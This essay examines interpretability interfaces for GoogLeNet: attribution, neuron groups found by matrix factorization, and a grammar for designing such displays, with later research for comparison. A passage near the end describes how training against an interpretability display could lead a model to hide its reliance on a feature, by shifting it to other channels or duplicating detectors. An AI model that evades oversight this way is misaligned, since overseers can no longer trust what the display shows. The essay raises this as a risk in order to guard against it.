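A neuron in a convolutional layer calculates a weighted sum of the activations below it, adds an offset and replaces a negative result with zero. The claim about adjacent layers holds only before that replacement. The function $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ is such a neuron, with weights of 1 and an offset of −1, so path dependence already exists across a single layer. Before negative values are replaced, each input contributes its activation times its weight, regardless of the order. In this example, $a$ contributes 1, $b$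 contributes 1 and the offset takes 1 away.

The layers in the interfaces are also not always adjacent in this sense. Only about a fifth of mixed4d's channels are computed from mixed4c by a single convolution. The 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 convolutions take their input from a narrow intermediate layer that sets its negative values to zero, and the remaining channels follow a max pooling step. For most channels the relationship isn't one linear step, but attribution from mixed4c to mixed4d is probably still far more reliable than attribution from the pixels to the output.

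The claim about high-level features has better support than it did in 2018, when it rested on the team's experience. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, tested how well eight attribution methods rank concepts by importance. The concepts were directions that matrix factorization had found in a layer's activations. The researchers used three measures:

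- Deletion removes the concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the class score falls.
- Insertion starts with nothing and adds the concepts back.
- Fidelity removes concepts at random and checks how closely the changes in the output match the importance that the method had assigned to them.

They proved that activation times gradient is optimal on all three measures at the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Integrated gradients and two methods based on masking are equally good there. A class score is a weighted sum of concept strengths, so removing a concept lowers the score by exactly the concept's strength times its weight, which is what activation times gradient calculates. Because the concepts don't interact, the best order to remove them is from the largest contribution to the smallest. The gradient alone, which TCAV uses, has no such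 guarantee. A concept with a weight of 2 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with a weight of 1 and a strength of 3 contributes 3, but the gradient would rank the first higher.

The theorem does not apply to earlier layers, so its guarantee covers GoogLeNet at mixed5b but not at mixed4d, three Inception modules earlier. At mixed5b the attributions are exact, but the positions are very coarse. Fel and colleagues measured faithfulness at four depths of ResNet50, on ten ImageNet classes, and found that importance estimates were generally worse in earlier layers, which agrees with what Olah and colleagues had noticed.

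One can check the formula for a channel in mixed4d by setting the channel to zero, recalculating the layers above it, and comparing the drop in the Labrador score with the channel's attribution. Doing this for all 528 channels takes 528 partial runs of a small network, so an interface could display both numbers and flag the channels where they disagree. However, removing either input in the second row of the table would show no effect. Sundararajan and colleagues also warned that a network may behave oddly on altered images because it has never seen anything like them, and the same may be true of altered activations. But removal measures the actual change in the score, which the formula only predicts from a slope.

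### Reading the weights instead

Some of the same researchers later turned from attribution to the weights themselves. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its instructions. They show how to read the weights between two layers of GoogLeNet by placing a synthetic image next to each neuron. For a car detector, they pictured the features that its weights favor at each position, and the pictures show windows above wheels. An attribution explains the network's response to one image, but the weights are the same for every image, so reading them requires no baseline or path. However, the weights alone don't show whether a connection was in use when the network classified a particular image.

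This works well for neighbouring layers. To connect layers further apart, the researchers multiply the weight matrices in between, ignoring the steps that set negative values to zero, and call the result expanded weights. They find these especially helpful for skipping the narrow intermediate layers, whose neurons are often polysemantic.

The method fails in the same way as the totals for channels A and B. Unit 345 of mixed3b detects boundaries between fine texture and smooth areas, whichever side the texture is on, by combining detectors for the two arrangements. At any given place, a fine-texture neuron two layers earlier excites one kind of detector and inhibits the other, so the two effects cancel in the expanded weights. The boundary detector appears not to depend on fine texture, although it does.

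## Neuron groups found by matrix factorization

Attribution totals lose too much detail, but mixed4d has 103,488 neurons, far too many to read one by one. Even its 528 channels are a lot, and Olah and colleagues thought a person would need hours to go through the long tail of channels that each affect the label slightly.

Many channels and positions are active together and make more sense as one unit, while others are barely active and can be left out of an overview. Olah and colleagues therefore use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to find better units, called neuron groups. Their activation grids also use NMF, to make neighbouring pictures consistent.

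### From one table to six groups

For mixed4d, the procedure has four steps:

1. Flatten the block of activations into a table $A$ with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel.
2. Find a table $P$ of 196 by 6 numbers and a table $M$ of 6 by 528 numbers, with no negative entries in either, whose product is as close as possible to $A$.
3. Lay out each column of $P$ as a 14 by 14 map. It shows where one group is active.
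4. Take the matching row of $M$, which gives the group's mix of channels, and make a synthetic image that excites mixed4d in that direction.

Lucid uses the factorization routine from scikit-learn, an open-source Python library. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.NMF* documentation, the routine by default minimizes half the squared error:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\sum_{k=1}^{528}\Big(A_{ik} - \sum_{j=1}^{6} P_{ij}\,M_{jk}\Big)^2$$

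The two small tables contain 4,344 numbers in place of 103,488.

To see what the routine looks for, take a layer with three channels, which detect floppy ears, fur and grass, and four positions:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ear | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Tip of the ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge of the ear | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. An ear group has the mix (2, 1, 0) and strengths of 3, 1, 3 and 0 at the four positions. A grass group has the mix (0, 0, 1) and strengths of 0, 0, 4 and 4. Both groups are active at the edge of the ear, since 3 × (2, 1, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (6, 3, 4). An activation grid would show a single picture there, with the ear and the grass mixed together, while the groups represent them separately.

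If negative numbers were allowed, the directions (6, 3, 4) and (6, 3, 0) would reproduce the table just as well, but the lawn would then be (6, 3, 4) minus (6, 3, 0), or "the edge of an ear without the ear". Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) argue in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* that this kind of cancellation makes the components from principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method without the non-negativity constraint, hard to interpret one at a time. Olah and colleagues say that the constraint makes the groups less efficient at representing the activations, but that in their experience the groups seem more independent and meaningful. The constraint also suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative.

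Requiring non-negative numbers doesn't always give a unique factorization. If the lawn were outside the frame, so that grass appeared only at the edge of the ear, the mixes (6, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 4) would reproduce the other three rows without negative numbers. The display could then show "ear" and "ear with grass" instead of "ear" and "grass", with zero squared error either way.

The calculation ignores where the positions are. As Collins and colleagues note, one could shuffle the rows of $A$ without affecting the result. So if a group's map forms a compact patch over the puppy's head, the compactness comes from the activations, not the method. Brightness can be compared between places within one map, but less reliably between maps. Doubling a group's strengths in $P$ and halving its mix in $M$ leaves the product unchanged, so the scale of each map is arbitrary. Lucid's notebook divides all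 the maps by the same number before drawing them, so one may look brighter than another only because of how the routine happened to split the scale.

### The puppy and the kitten in six groups

Lucid's notebook on neuron groups applies the method to the photograph of the puppy and the kitten. It numbers the six groups from left to right according to where their maps peak, and gives each a colour and an 80-pixel synthetic image. When the user points at one of these images, the display shows only that group's map.

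The notebook also estimates how much each group contributed to a class, using activation times gradient with the group's share of the activations in place of a single neuron's:

$$R_c^{(j)} = \sum_{i,k} P_{ij}\,M_{jk}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ik}}$$

The results are below. The last column is the difference between the two classes, calculated before rounding.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
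|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |
| Total | 4.37 | −0.17 | 4.54 |

Groups 1 and 2 strongly support "Labrador retriever" and count slightly against "tiger cat". Groups 5 and 6 do the opposite. The groups are numbered from left to right, so this is consistent with a puppy on the left and a kitten on the right. Group 4 supports both classes about equally, so it does little to distinguish them, although it may help rule out a class like "sports car".

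Group 3 is the easiest to misread. It lowers the Labrador score by 1.20, so a user who looks only at that column will conclude that it counted against the label. But it lowers the "tiger cat" score by more, and the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$\frac{P_{\text{Labrador}}}{P_{\text{tiger cat}}} = e^{S_{\text{Labrador}} - S_{\text{tiger cat}}}$$

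By this estimate, group 3 multiplies the odds of "Labrador retriever" against "tiger cat" by $e^{0.78}$, or about 2.2.

Each entry is still a total over 196 positions and 528 channels, so the 3.75 for group 1 may combine larger positive and negative contributions. This probably loses less information than totals by channel, because the neurons in a group at least fire in the same places. The numbers also don't show what group 3 detected, so the user has to rely on the map and the synthetic image, and it is uncertain whether people read such images correctly. The notebook prints the contributions as plain text, separately from its display, so a user has to match them to the groups by counting from the left.

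### Why the totals are not the class scores

It is tempting to read 4.37 and −0.17 as the scores for the two classes, and to conclude that GoogLeNet saw no cat. The totals differ from the scores partly because six groups reproduce the activations only approximately. If $E$ is the part of $A$ that the groups leave out, so that $A = PM + E$, then

$$\sum_{j} R_c^{(j)} = \sum_{i,k} A_{ik}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ik}} - \sum_{i,k} E_{ik}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ik}}$$

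The routine keeps $E$ small without regard to the gradient, so a weak detector that matters a lot to the score can end up almost entirely in $E$. The notebook doesn't calculate the last term, though it already has the numbers to do so.

Even a perfect factorization would give only activation times gradient, and these contributions generally don't add up to the score. Because of this, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, uses integrated gradients instead, with all activations at zero as the baseline. The paper applies the idea of neuron groups to a network that plays a video game.

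A score of zero has no special meaning, since adding the same amount to all 1,000 scores leaves every probability unchanged. GoogLeNet can therefore rank "tiger cat" among its top guesses even though the total for that class is −0.17.

### Activations, gradients or attributions

The six groups above describe the activations, but one can factorize other tables, and Olah and colleagues base the choice on what the user wants to know. Factorizing the activations summarizes what the network detected, the gradients what would change its answer, and the attributions what produced its answer. They add that one can balance these aims.

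The choice between factorizing activations and factorizing attributions matters because minimizing squared error favors groups that cover large activations, whatever their effect. If a lawn fills half the photograph, the routine may use one or two of its six groups for grass, even if the grass does nothing for "Labrador retriever". Factorizing the attributions would drop the lawn and leave more groups for the animals. However, the groups would then depend on the class the user asks about, and any error in the attribution method would affect the groups as well as the numbers beside them.

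Attributions can also be negative, which NMF doesn't allow. Hilton and colleagues worked around this by putting the positive and negative parts in separate rows, so that a row of +3 and −2 becomes (3, 0) and (0, 2). Their network plays CoinRun, a game in which a character must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin, and they explained the network's estimate of its chance of success. With only a few groups, factorizing attributions usually picked out more important objects than factorizing activations did. When the network gave extreme outputs, a large part of the attribution often fell outside all the groups. The interface showed this part as a separate "residual", which the 2018 notebook doesn't have.

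The researchers also tested whether the network used their groups. They edited its weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw group's direction. Over 10,000 levels, the edited network lost 12.76% to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its losses to other objects barely changed. This is much better evidence than a plausible picture, because the group's label predicted which mistakes the network would make. But the original network lost 32.20% of levels when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

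### Making the groups of successive layers fit together

A user who wants to see how GoogLeNet builds a dog's head out of ears and fur needs neuron groups in several layers. If each layer is factorized separately, the groups may not correspond across layers. For an image of a dog and a cat, an earlier layer might have a single fur group covering both animals, while a later layer has a dog group and a cat group. The diagram then shows the fur group contributing to both later groups, without separating the dog's fur from the cat's.

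Olah and colleagues therefore start from the later layer's groups and adjust the earlier layer's table before factorizing it. Say the later layer has a dog group and a cat group, and a fur channel in the earlier layer has an activation of 4 over the puppy and 4 over the kitten:

1. Calculate the attribution of each earlier neuron to each later group. Over the puppy, fur might have +3 for the dog group and −1 for the cat group. Over the kitten, it might have 0 and +2.
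2. Replace the fur column with two columns, "fur for dog" and "fur for cat", and divide each activation between them in proportion to the absolute size of its attributions. The 4 over the puppy becomes 3 and 1, and the 4 over the kitten becomes 0 and 4.
3. Factorize the wider table.
4. Add up the two fur entries in each resulting channel mix, to get back to a single fur channel.

In the original table, the fur channel looked the same over both animals, which gave the routine no basis for separating them. In the wider table, the two rows are (3, 1) and (0, 4), so the routine tends to find one fur group on the puppy and another on the kitten. With six later groups, the table for mixed4a, which has 512 channels, grows from 196 by 512 to 196 by 3,072.

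Taking the absolute value is a weak point because a group in the earlier layer can then combine neurons that strengthen a later group with neurons that suppress it. Over the puppy, for example, fur counted against the cat group, yet a quarter of fur's activation goes into the "fur for cat" column, as if it had supported the cat. Olah and colleagues said they weren't confident in their formulation and wouldn't be surprised if later work replaced it.

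Later researchers tried other ways to relate groups across layers. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) factorizes several layers at once and makes them share one table, which records how strongly each concept is present in each photograph. The layers' concepts therefore match by construction, but two groups match because they are active in the same photographs, which doesn't mean that the earlier group helped produce the later one. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* instead deletes the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks up the feature closest to that vector. In GoogLeNet, this connected features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, and from there to features for fluffy white dogs and dog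 legs in mixed4d. Deleting a vector measures an actual effect, but the method follows only the strongest link at each step.

### One photograph, and a number that somebody has to pick

The factorization fits the groups to one photograph, and the article says that reusing them on another would not be effective. Group 1 for the puppy therefore has no counterpart in a photograph of a beagle. The interface can't show where group 1 is active in other photographs, so a user can't check that way whether it stands for "dog's head."

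The user also has to choose the number of groups. Lucid's notebook uses six for the puppy and kitten and five for a picture of flowers, and gives no reason for either. Collins and colleagues show that this choice can greatly change what the network appears to detect. For photographs of a gymnast, one group covered most of her body. Two groups separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated arms from legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. None of these descriptions is wrong, but someone who saw only the one-group result would think that the network detects a body, while someone who saw the four-group result might think it detects limbs and gym equipment. Collins and colleagues also warn that a single group may cover the background instead of the object.

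NMF doesn't guarantee that groups split up neatly, as the gymnast's did. Adding a seventh component in PCA leaves the first six unchanged, but adding a seventh group in NMF can change the other six, as *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) points out. That study compared two to seven groups for data on library events and chose three. It refitted the groups with one year's events left out at a time, then checked how well they reproduced the missing year and how much they had changed. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) found that, for grey-scale images, the components stay the same under noise and different random starting points as long as their number is close to a value estimated from the data. With far more components, they are no longer stable in either way.

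A neuron-group display could use the same tests. It could factorize the photograph's activations several times, with different starting points and with five, six and seven groups, and mark the groups that recur. A group that appeared only when the user asked for exactly six would be a poor basis for an explanation.

### Groups shared by many photographs

Stacking the tables extends the factorization from one photograph to many. With 100 photographs, $A$ has 19,600 rows, and the factorization finds one set of channel mixes for all the photographs and a separate position map for each. Collins and colleagues published this method in June 2018, three months after the Distill article, and believed they were the first to apply NMF to the activations of a trained network. They used the last convolutional layer of VGG19, another image classifier, and sets of 5 to 41 photographs. The groups marked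 matching parts across photographs, including parts of the Taj Mahal, which is not one of the network's classes.

They also compared the maps with outlines that people had drawn. With a single group, the overlap was 65% for a set of elephant photographs and 41% for the Taj Mahal. Three methods designed to find such outlines scored between 43% and 75% on the elephants and between 48% and 91% on the Taj Mahal. Cleaning up the edges afterwards raised the single-group scores to 76% and 51%, so part of the shortfall comes from the coarse grid. The groups are in roughly the right places, but their borders are unreliable.

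Later methods used shared groups to explain whole classes. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), Zhang and colleagues developed ICE, which learns one set of channel mixes for a layer and then calculates a position map for every new photograph. They compared three ways of finding the mixes, and NMF gave the most interpretable ones. *CRAFT* (2022) factorizes the activations of small crops, averaged over all the positions in each crop, so its groups describe what is present but not where.

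Sharing the mixes across photographs lets a user test a group on new photographs, but the groups fit any single photograph less well. If only one photograph in a thousand contains a collar with a bell, the collar probably won't get a group, even if it determined that photograph's label.

### How NMF compares with other factorizations

Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that several popular concept extraction methods solve the same problem under different constraints. All approximate a table of activations by the product of two smaller tables. NMF forbids negative entries, PCA requires the directions to be at right angles to one another, and K-means, a clustering method, assigns each row to exactly one direction. In the example with the ear and the grass, K-means would have to assign the edge of the ear to either the "ear" or the "grass" cluster, or create a third cluster for it.

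They compared the three on the second-to-last layer of three classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 photographs each. For ResNet50, the results were:

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of zero strengths (higher is sparser) | Change between subsets of the data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

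PCA has the lowest error because it provably minimizes error for a given number of directions. It can also reconstruct negative activations, but these layers never produce them. NMF is only slightly less accurate, and nearly half of its strengths are zero, so a typical photograph involves only some of the concepts. Its concepts also change much less when extracted from a different part of the data. The methods ranked in the same order on all three measures for the other two classifiers, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2.

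Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF is the best compromise. This supports the judgment Olah and colleagues had made by eye, although the finding concerns groups shared by many photographs and a layer near the output. In ResNet50, the measures were generally worse in earlier layers, which is a reason for caution about groups in mixed4d. None of the measures tests whether the groups mean anything to a person. An error of 0.57 is also large, so even the groups that Fel and colleagues recommend leave out much of what the layer computed.

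### Preserving the classifier's predictions

A group can describe the activations well and still be irrelevant to the label. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard, where grass may account for much of the activation but contribute nothing to the classification. The groups can also leave out the part of the activations that the classifier needs.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, tested how often a network's output changes when its activations are rebuilt from the groups. They took photographs that ResNet34 classified correctly, replaced the activations of its second-to-last layer with the rebuilt version, and ran the rest of the network. With CRAFT's groups, it still gave the right label for only 40% of the photographs of trains. For other classes, such as English springer, the label stayed the same but the probabilities shifted considerably.

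Their remedy is to add a second term to the factorization:

$$\frac{1}{2}\|A - PM\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{r_c}$$

$q$ contains the network's probabilities for the real activations and $r$ its probabilities for the rebuilt ones. The term is zero when the two agree. If $q = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.4)$, the label is the same but the term is about 0.23, so it also penalizes changes that don't affect the label. The sum of the absolute differences between $q$ and $r$ is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the term limits how far the probabilities can move. In the example the sum is 0.6 and the limit is 0.67. The ordinary NMF routines can't handle the extra term, so FACE updates $P$ and $M$ in turn with small gradient steps and resets any negative entry to zero.

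For ResNet34 on ImageNet, with 25 groups per class, FACE reproduced the activations less accurately than CRAFT (squared error of 0.497 against 0.451) but the predictions slightly more accurately (KL term of 0.220 against 0.240). Its lead on the KL term was larger for MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400). This was expected, because FACE was trained to reduce that term. Deletion is a fairer test. It removes the groups in order of importance, and a higher score means accuracy falls faster. For ResNet34, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484.

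Both the deletion score and the corresponding score for adding groups back rose sharply between 5 and 25 groups and then levelled off. These groups were for a whole class, and one photograph should need fewer, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that five or six are always enough.

FACE sometimes gives different results from other methods. For "rabbit", CRAFT ranks the head first, while FACE ranks the fur on the body first. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that people's intuitions about heads mislead them. They may be right, but the extra term doesn't prove it, because it depends only on the product $PM$, and different pairs of tables can have the same product. In the toy example without the lawn, "ear" and "grass" give exactly the same rebuilt activations as "ear" and "ear with grass", so the classifier's predictions can't be used to choose between the two pairs. Bhusal and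 colleagues acknowledge that they did no study with people and don't know how the extra term affects how easily people understand the groups.

One could apply the same check to the 2018 interface without changing the method. Replacing mixed4d's activations with $PM$ and running the rest of GoogLeNet once would show whether the six groups are enough to produce the label "Labrador retriever". If the label changed, the display would not summarize the reasons for the network's answer.

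### Sparse autoencoders solve a different problem

Sparse autoencoders also approximate activations as sums of a few directions, and the 2023 framework treats them as a version of the same factorization. In practice the two methods differ mainly in scale. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* trained an autoencoder on about a billion activation vectors from ImageNet for each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder has 16 times as many features as its layer has channels (8,448 for mixed4d) and allows up to 32 to be active at a position. The neuron-group method finds six directions from the 196 vectors of one photograph, and all six can be active at every position.

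An autoencoder's features stay the same from one photograph to the next, so a user can collect examples of each feature and learn what it responds to. Having many features also helps to separate the different meanings of a single neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) examines unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. An autoencoder split the unit mainly into two features that each responded to one of the curves and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on activity, the mixed feature shrank and the other two grew. The autoencoder also found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic result.

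Even an autoencoder leaves too many active features in a layer for a person to read. With 32 active features at each of 196 positions, a single photograph can have 6,272 non-zero values in mixed4d. That is far fewer than 103,488, but an interface would still need some way to group them. Six neuron groups fit on a screen, but each may combine several detectors that happened to fire together in one photograph.

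In the experiments that Fel and colleagues reported in *Archetypal SAE*, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of four large vision models more accurately than relatives of NMF did at the same sparsity, but the directions they found were less consistent. Fel and colleagues had to use modified versions of NMF, because the activations of many newer networks can be negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used one such version on language models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. The groups of neurons it found were better than autoencoder features at steering the generated text towards a chosen concept.

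## The grammar for designing interfaces

Designers can create many displays by combining synthetic images, attributions and several ways of dividing a layer. Olah and colleagues offer a common vocabulary, which they call a grammar, for describing these displays. They wanted designers to explore the possibilities systematically and judge each one against a goal.

### Elements and their parts

In this grammar, an interface is a union of elements, and each element combines four things:

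- The content is what the element shows, such as activations or attributions.
- The style is how it shows them, for example with synthetic images or with ordinary charts such as heatmaps and bars.
- The substrate is the part of the network that the content belongs to. It consists of the layers on display and the units into which the designer divides them, such as channels or positions.
- The operations change the content before the user sees it. They may filter it or carry it over to another substrate, as when a display lays a channel's activations over the photograph.

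A semantic dictionary, for instance, shows the activations of a hidden layer's neurons as synthetic images, and its operation is sorting.

The article mentions that one could write this down as a formal grammar, but it presents the idea as a drawing. The layers and their units form a grid, and points and connections on the grid stand for the content and its style. A formal version might start with two rules:

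$$\text{interface} \to \text{element} \;\mid\; \text{element} \cup \text{interface}$$

$$\text{element} \to (\text{content},\ \text{style},\ \text{substrate},\ \text{operations})$$

These rules also allow nonsensical designs, so a useful formal grammar would need more rules to exclude them. For example, a rule could forbid titling a map of activations "evidence for Labrador retriever", because activations, unlike attributions, have no target such as a class. The article has no such rules and leaves these decisions to the designer.

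### Labrador retriever or tiger cat

The article's opening figure compares two labels, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", for the photograph of the puppy and the kitten. Olah and colleagues use it to show how a designer would build up an interface:

1. Take mixed4d as the substrate, divide it into channels and show each channel as a synthetic image.
2. Calculate each channel's attribution to the two classes, and use it to filter the channels.
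3. When the user points at a channel, show a heatmap of its activations.

The first step gives the channels a meaning, the second cuts 528 of them to a few, and the third shows where each one fired. The description leaves open how to filter, and this can change the explanation a great deal. Suppose three channels have these attributions:

| Channel | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
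| Floppy ear | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Fur | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Pointed ear | −0.4 | 1.2 | −1.6 |

A display that sorts features by attribution to "Labrador retriever" puts fur first. A display that sorts them by the difference in attribution between that class and a competing one puts the floppy ear first and fur last among the evidence for the dog. The second display shows why one class beat the other. The grammar describes both displays as filtering by output attribution, so two designs with the same description can give a user different reasons for the same label.

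Describing the figure this way helps with the heatmap, which users can easily mistake for a map of attributions. A written specification shows explicitly that the content changes between the second and third steps, so a designer would probably notice the change.

### The article's interfaces in the same terms

The table describes the article's five main interfaces in terms of the grammar.

| Interface | Substrate | Content | Style | Operations |
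|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Neurons at one position | Activations | Synthetic images and bars | Sort by size and keep the strongest |
| Activation grid | Positions of a layer | Activation vectors | One synthetic image per position | Scale each cell by the length of its vector |
| Spatial attribution | Positions of several layers | Activation vectors; attribution to classes and between layers | Activation grids, colours, heatmaps and a list of classes | Reduce 1,000 attributions to a colour |
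| Channel attribution | Channels of several layers | Attribution to classes and between layers; activations | Synthetic images, a heatmap and a list of classes | Keep the channels with the largest attributions; carry activations over to the photograph |
| Neuron groups | Groups from NMF, in one layer or several | Activations; attribution to classes and between groups | Synthetic images, coloured maps and a flow diagram | Carry each group's map over to the photograph |

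The interfaces for spatial and channel attribution look quite different on screen, but they differ mainly in their substrate. Neuron groups are harder to classify, because factorization is an operation on activations but produces new units that other elements use as a substrate. Olah and colleagues treat factorization as a choice of substrate because they regard how a designer breaks up a layer as a decision about the interface.

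The table covers a tiny part of what the grammar allows. Nine main layers, four ways of dividing each one (neurons, positions, channels or groups), two kinds of content and two styles give 144 possible elements and 10,296 pairs of them, without counting operations.

### Why the methods fit together

Olah and colleagues claim that methods which researchers had studied in isolation can serve as building blocks for one another. For the methods they chose, there is a mathematical reason. All of them work with directions in a layer's activations. Factorization produces directions, feature visualization can make an image for any direction, and the linear formula gives any direction an attribution. If an activation vector contains an amount $z$ of the direction $d$, that part's attribution to class $c$ is

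$$R_c = z\; d \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a[x, y, :]}$$

If a layer has two channels with gradients of 0.2 and −0.1, a direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ present with a strength of 5 accounts for activations of 3 and 4. These contribute 0.6 and −0.4, and the formula gives the direction their sum, 0.2, as its attribution. A designer can therefore group channels, split them or rotate the axes without changing the total attribution.

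This convenience comes from the linear formula, and many other methods lack it. Suppose we measure an input's importance by how much the output falls when we remove it. If the output is $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ and both inputs are 1, the output falls by 1 whether we remove $a$, $b$ or both, so the importance of the pair is not the sum of the importance of each input. A neuron-group interface that used removal instead of the linear formula would still run, but a user could no longer break a group's number down into the contributions of its channels.

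Errors also compound when an interface combines elements. If people read a synthetic image correctly 80% of the time, and the attribution beside it has the right sign 90% of the time, the reading and the sign will both be right in only about 72% of cases, provided the mistakes are independent. The grammar has no way to mark how reliable an element is, so a well-tested element and a speculative one look the same in a specification.

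### The interfaces that the team proposed but did not build

Satyanarayan and Olah worked out the grammar when the team already had demonstrations, so its fit with the team's own interfaces is weak evidence in its favour. A better test is whether it leads to designs that nobody had thought of, since a grammar that only described existing interfaces would not be much use to a designer.

The best example starts from the work of Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who in 2017 estimated how much each training example had influenced a model's prediction. Their method approximates what would happen to some quantity $q$ if training had given one example $e$ slightly more weight:

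$$\text{influence}(e) = -\nabla_\theta q^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(e)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L(e)$ is the training error on the example, and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the total training error. Koh and Liang used the model's error on a test photograph as $q$. Olah and colleagues suggest treating the training examples as another substrate, which would connect them to the rest of the grammar. A user could then ask which training photographs most influenced the label "Labrador retriever", which most caused the floppy-ear detectors to fire, and which most caused those detectors to raise the Labrador score.

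The formula answers the second question if $q$ is replaced with an activation, and the third if $q$ is replaced with an attribution. Both quantities depend on the weights, so the method applies in principle. In practice it takes a lot of computation, because $H$ has a row and a column for each of GoogLeNet's millions of weights. The approximation also assumes that training has settled at a minimum. The grammar helped here, because treating training examples as a substrate leads almost mechanically to the second and third interfaces.

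The team also proposed interfaces for comparing models, which could show how a network changes during training or when someone adapts it to a new task, or how the networks in a family differ. It is difficult to decide which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another. One could match each channel to the channel in the other network whose activations on the same photographs are most similar. But a polysemantic channel that responds to cats and cars might match one channel on photographs of cats and another on photographs of cars. The grammar can describe two networks side by side, but it doesn't address how to match their units, which is a research problem.

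The most ambitious proposal adds the network's weights as a substrate, so that people could use an interface to change a network as well as inspect it. When a goal is too subtle to write down as a formula, one way to train a model for it is to have people rate the model's outputs. Olah and colleagues point out that these ratings can miss problems, such as discrimination spread subtly through a model's behaviour or decisions with bad consequences that never occur in training. They therefore suggest that people could give feedback on how a model reached its decisions, to train models "to make them for the right reasons".

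Nearly all the techniques in the article are differentiable, which makes this technically possible. Suppose a person sees that GoogLeNet counts grass as evidence for "Labrador retriever" and objects. Training could then add a penalty to its usual objective $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L} + \mu \sum_{k \in G} R_c[k]^2$$

$G$ is the set of channels that the person rejected, $R_c[k]$ is the attribution of channel $k$ to the class, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

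The article warns in parentheses that, without care, this kind of training "may lead to the model fooling us", because it optimizes the model to look right in the interface. This can happen without any intention. Training could lower the penalty by removing the network's reliance on grass, which is what the person wanted. It could also move the same information into a channel outside $G$, perhaps one whose synthetic image looks like fur. Or it could produce two grass detectors that are each enough on their own. The linear formula would then give both an attribution close to zero, although the score still depends on them. In all three cases the interface would show no reliance on grass.

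The pictures can be made misleading too, as Geirhos and colleagues showed by deliberately modifying a network. Their result doesn't show how often ordinary training with feedback would have this effect, but the method doesn't prevent it. A sensible precaution would be to run a test that training never optimized for, such as removing the lawn from photographs and seeing whether the Labrador score falls.

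### Choosing between designs

Olah and colleagues also wanted the grammar to help designers weigh alternatives. The three goals they name are to emphasize what the network recognizes, show how its understanding develops, and keep the amount of information manageable. The article suggests choosing what to factorize based on the user's question, but otherwise doesn't explain how to get from a goal to a design, so the claim that the grammar helps designers weigh alternatives has the least support of those made for it.

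Research on charts had gone further decades earlier. Jock Mackinlay's *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (1986), which the article cites, describes a program that designs charts by itself. The program generates combinations of simple graphical parts and judges them by two criteria:

- Expressiveness requires a chart to convey all the facts in the data and only those facts. A bar chart of the countries where cars come from fails, because bars of different lengths suggest that some countries are greater than others.
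- Effectiveness concerns how accurately people can read a chart. For quantities, Mackinlay ranked position first and length second, with area several places lower.

Later grammars of charts served more to generate designs than to reject them. In Leland Wilkinson's *The Grammar of Graphics* (1999), a pie chart is a stacked bar chart in polar coordinates. Satyanarayan had also helped create Vega-Lite, a language in which a short specification produces an interactive chart. The 2018 grammar resembles these more than Mackinlay's program, because it has parts and ways to combine them but no test for rejecting a design.

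Mackinlay's criteria are still of some use for judging the article's interfaces. By his ranking, the bars in a semantic dictionary show the size of an activation better than the cell areas in an activation grid. The version of the grid that makes neighbouring pictures agree would fail his expressiveness criterion, because it may show all the snouts facing left even if the activations don't encode a direction.

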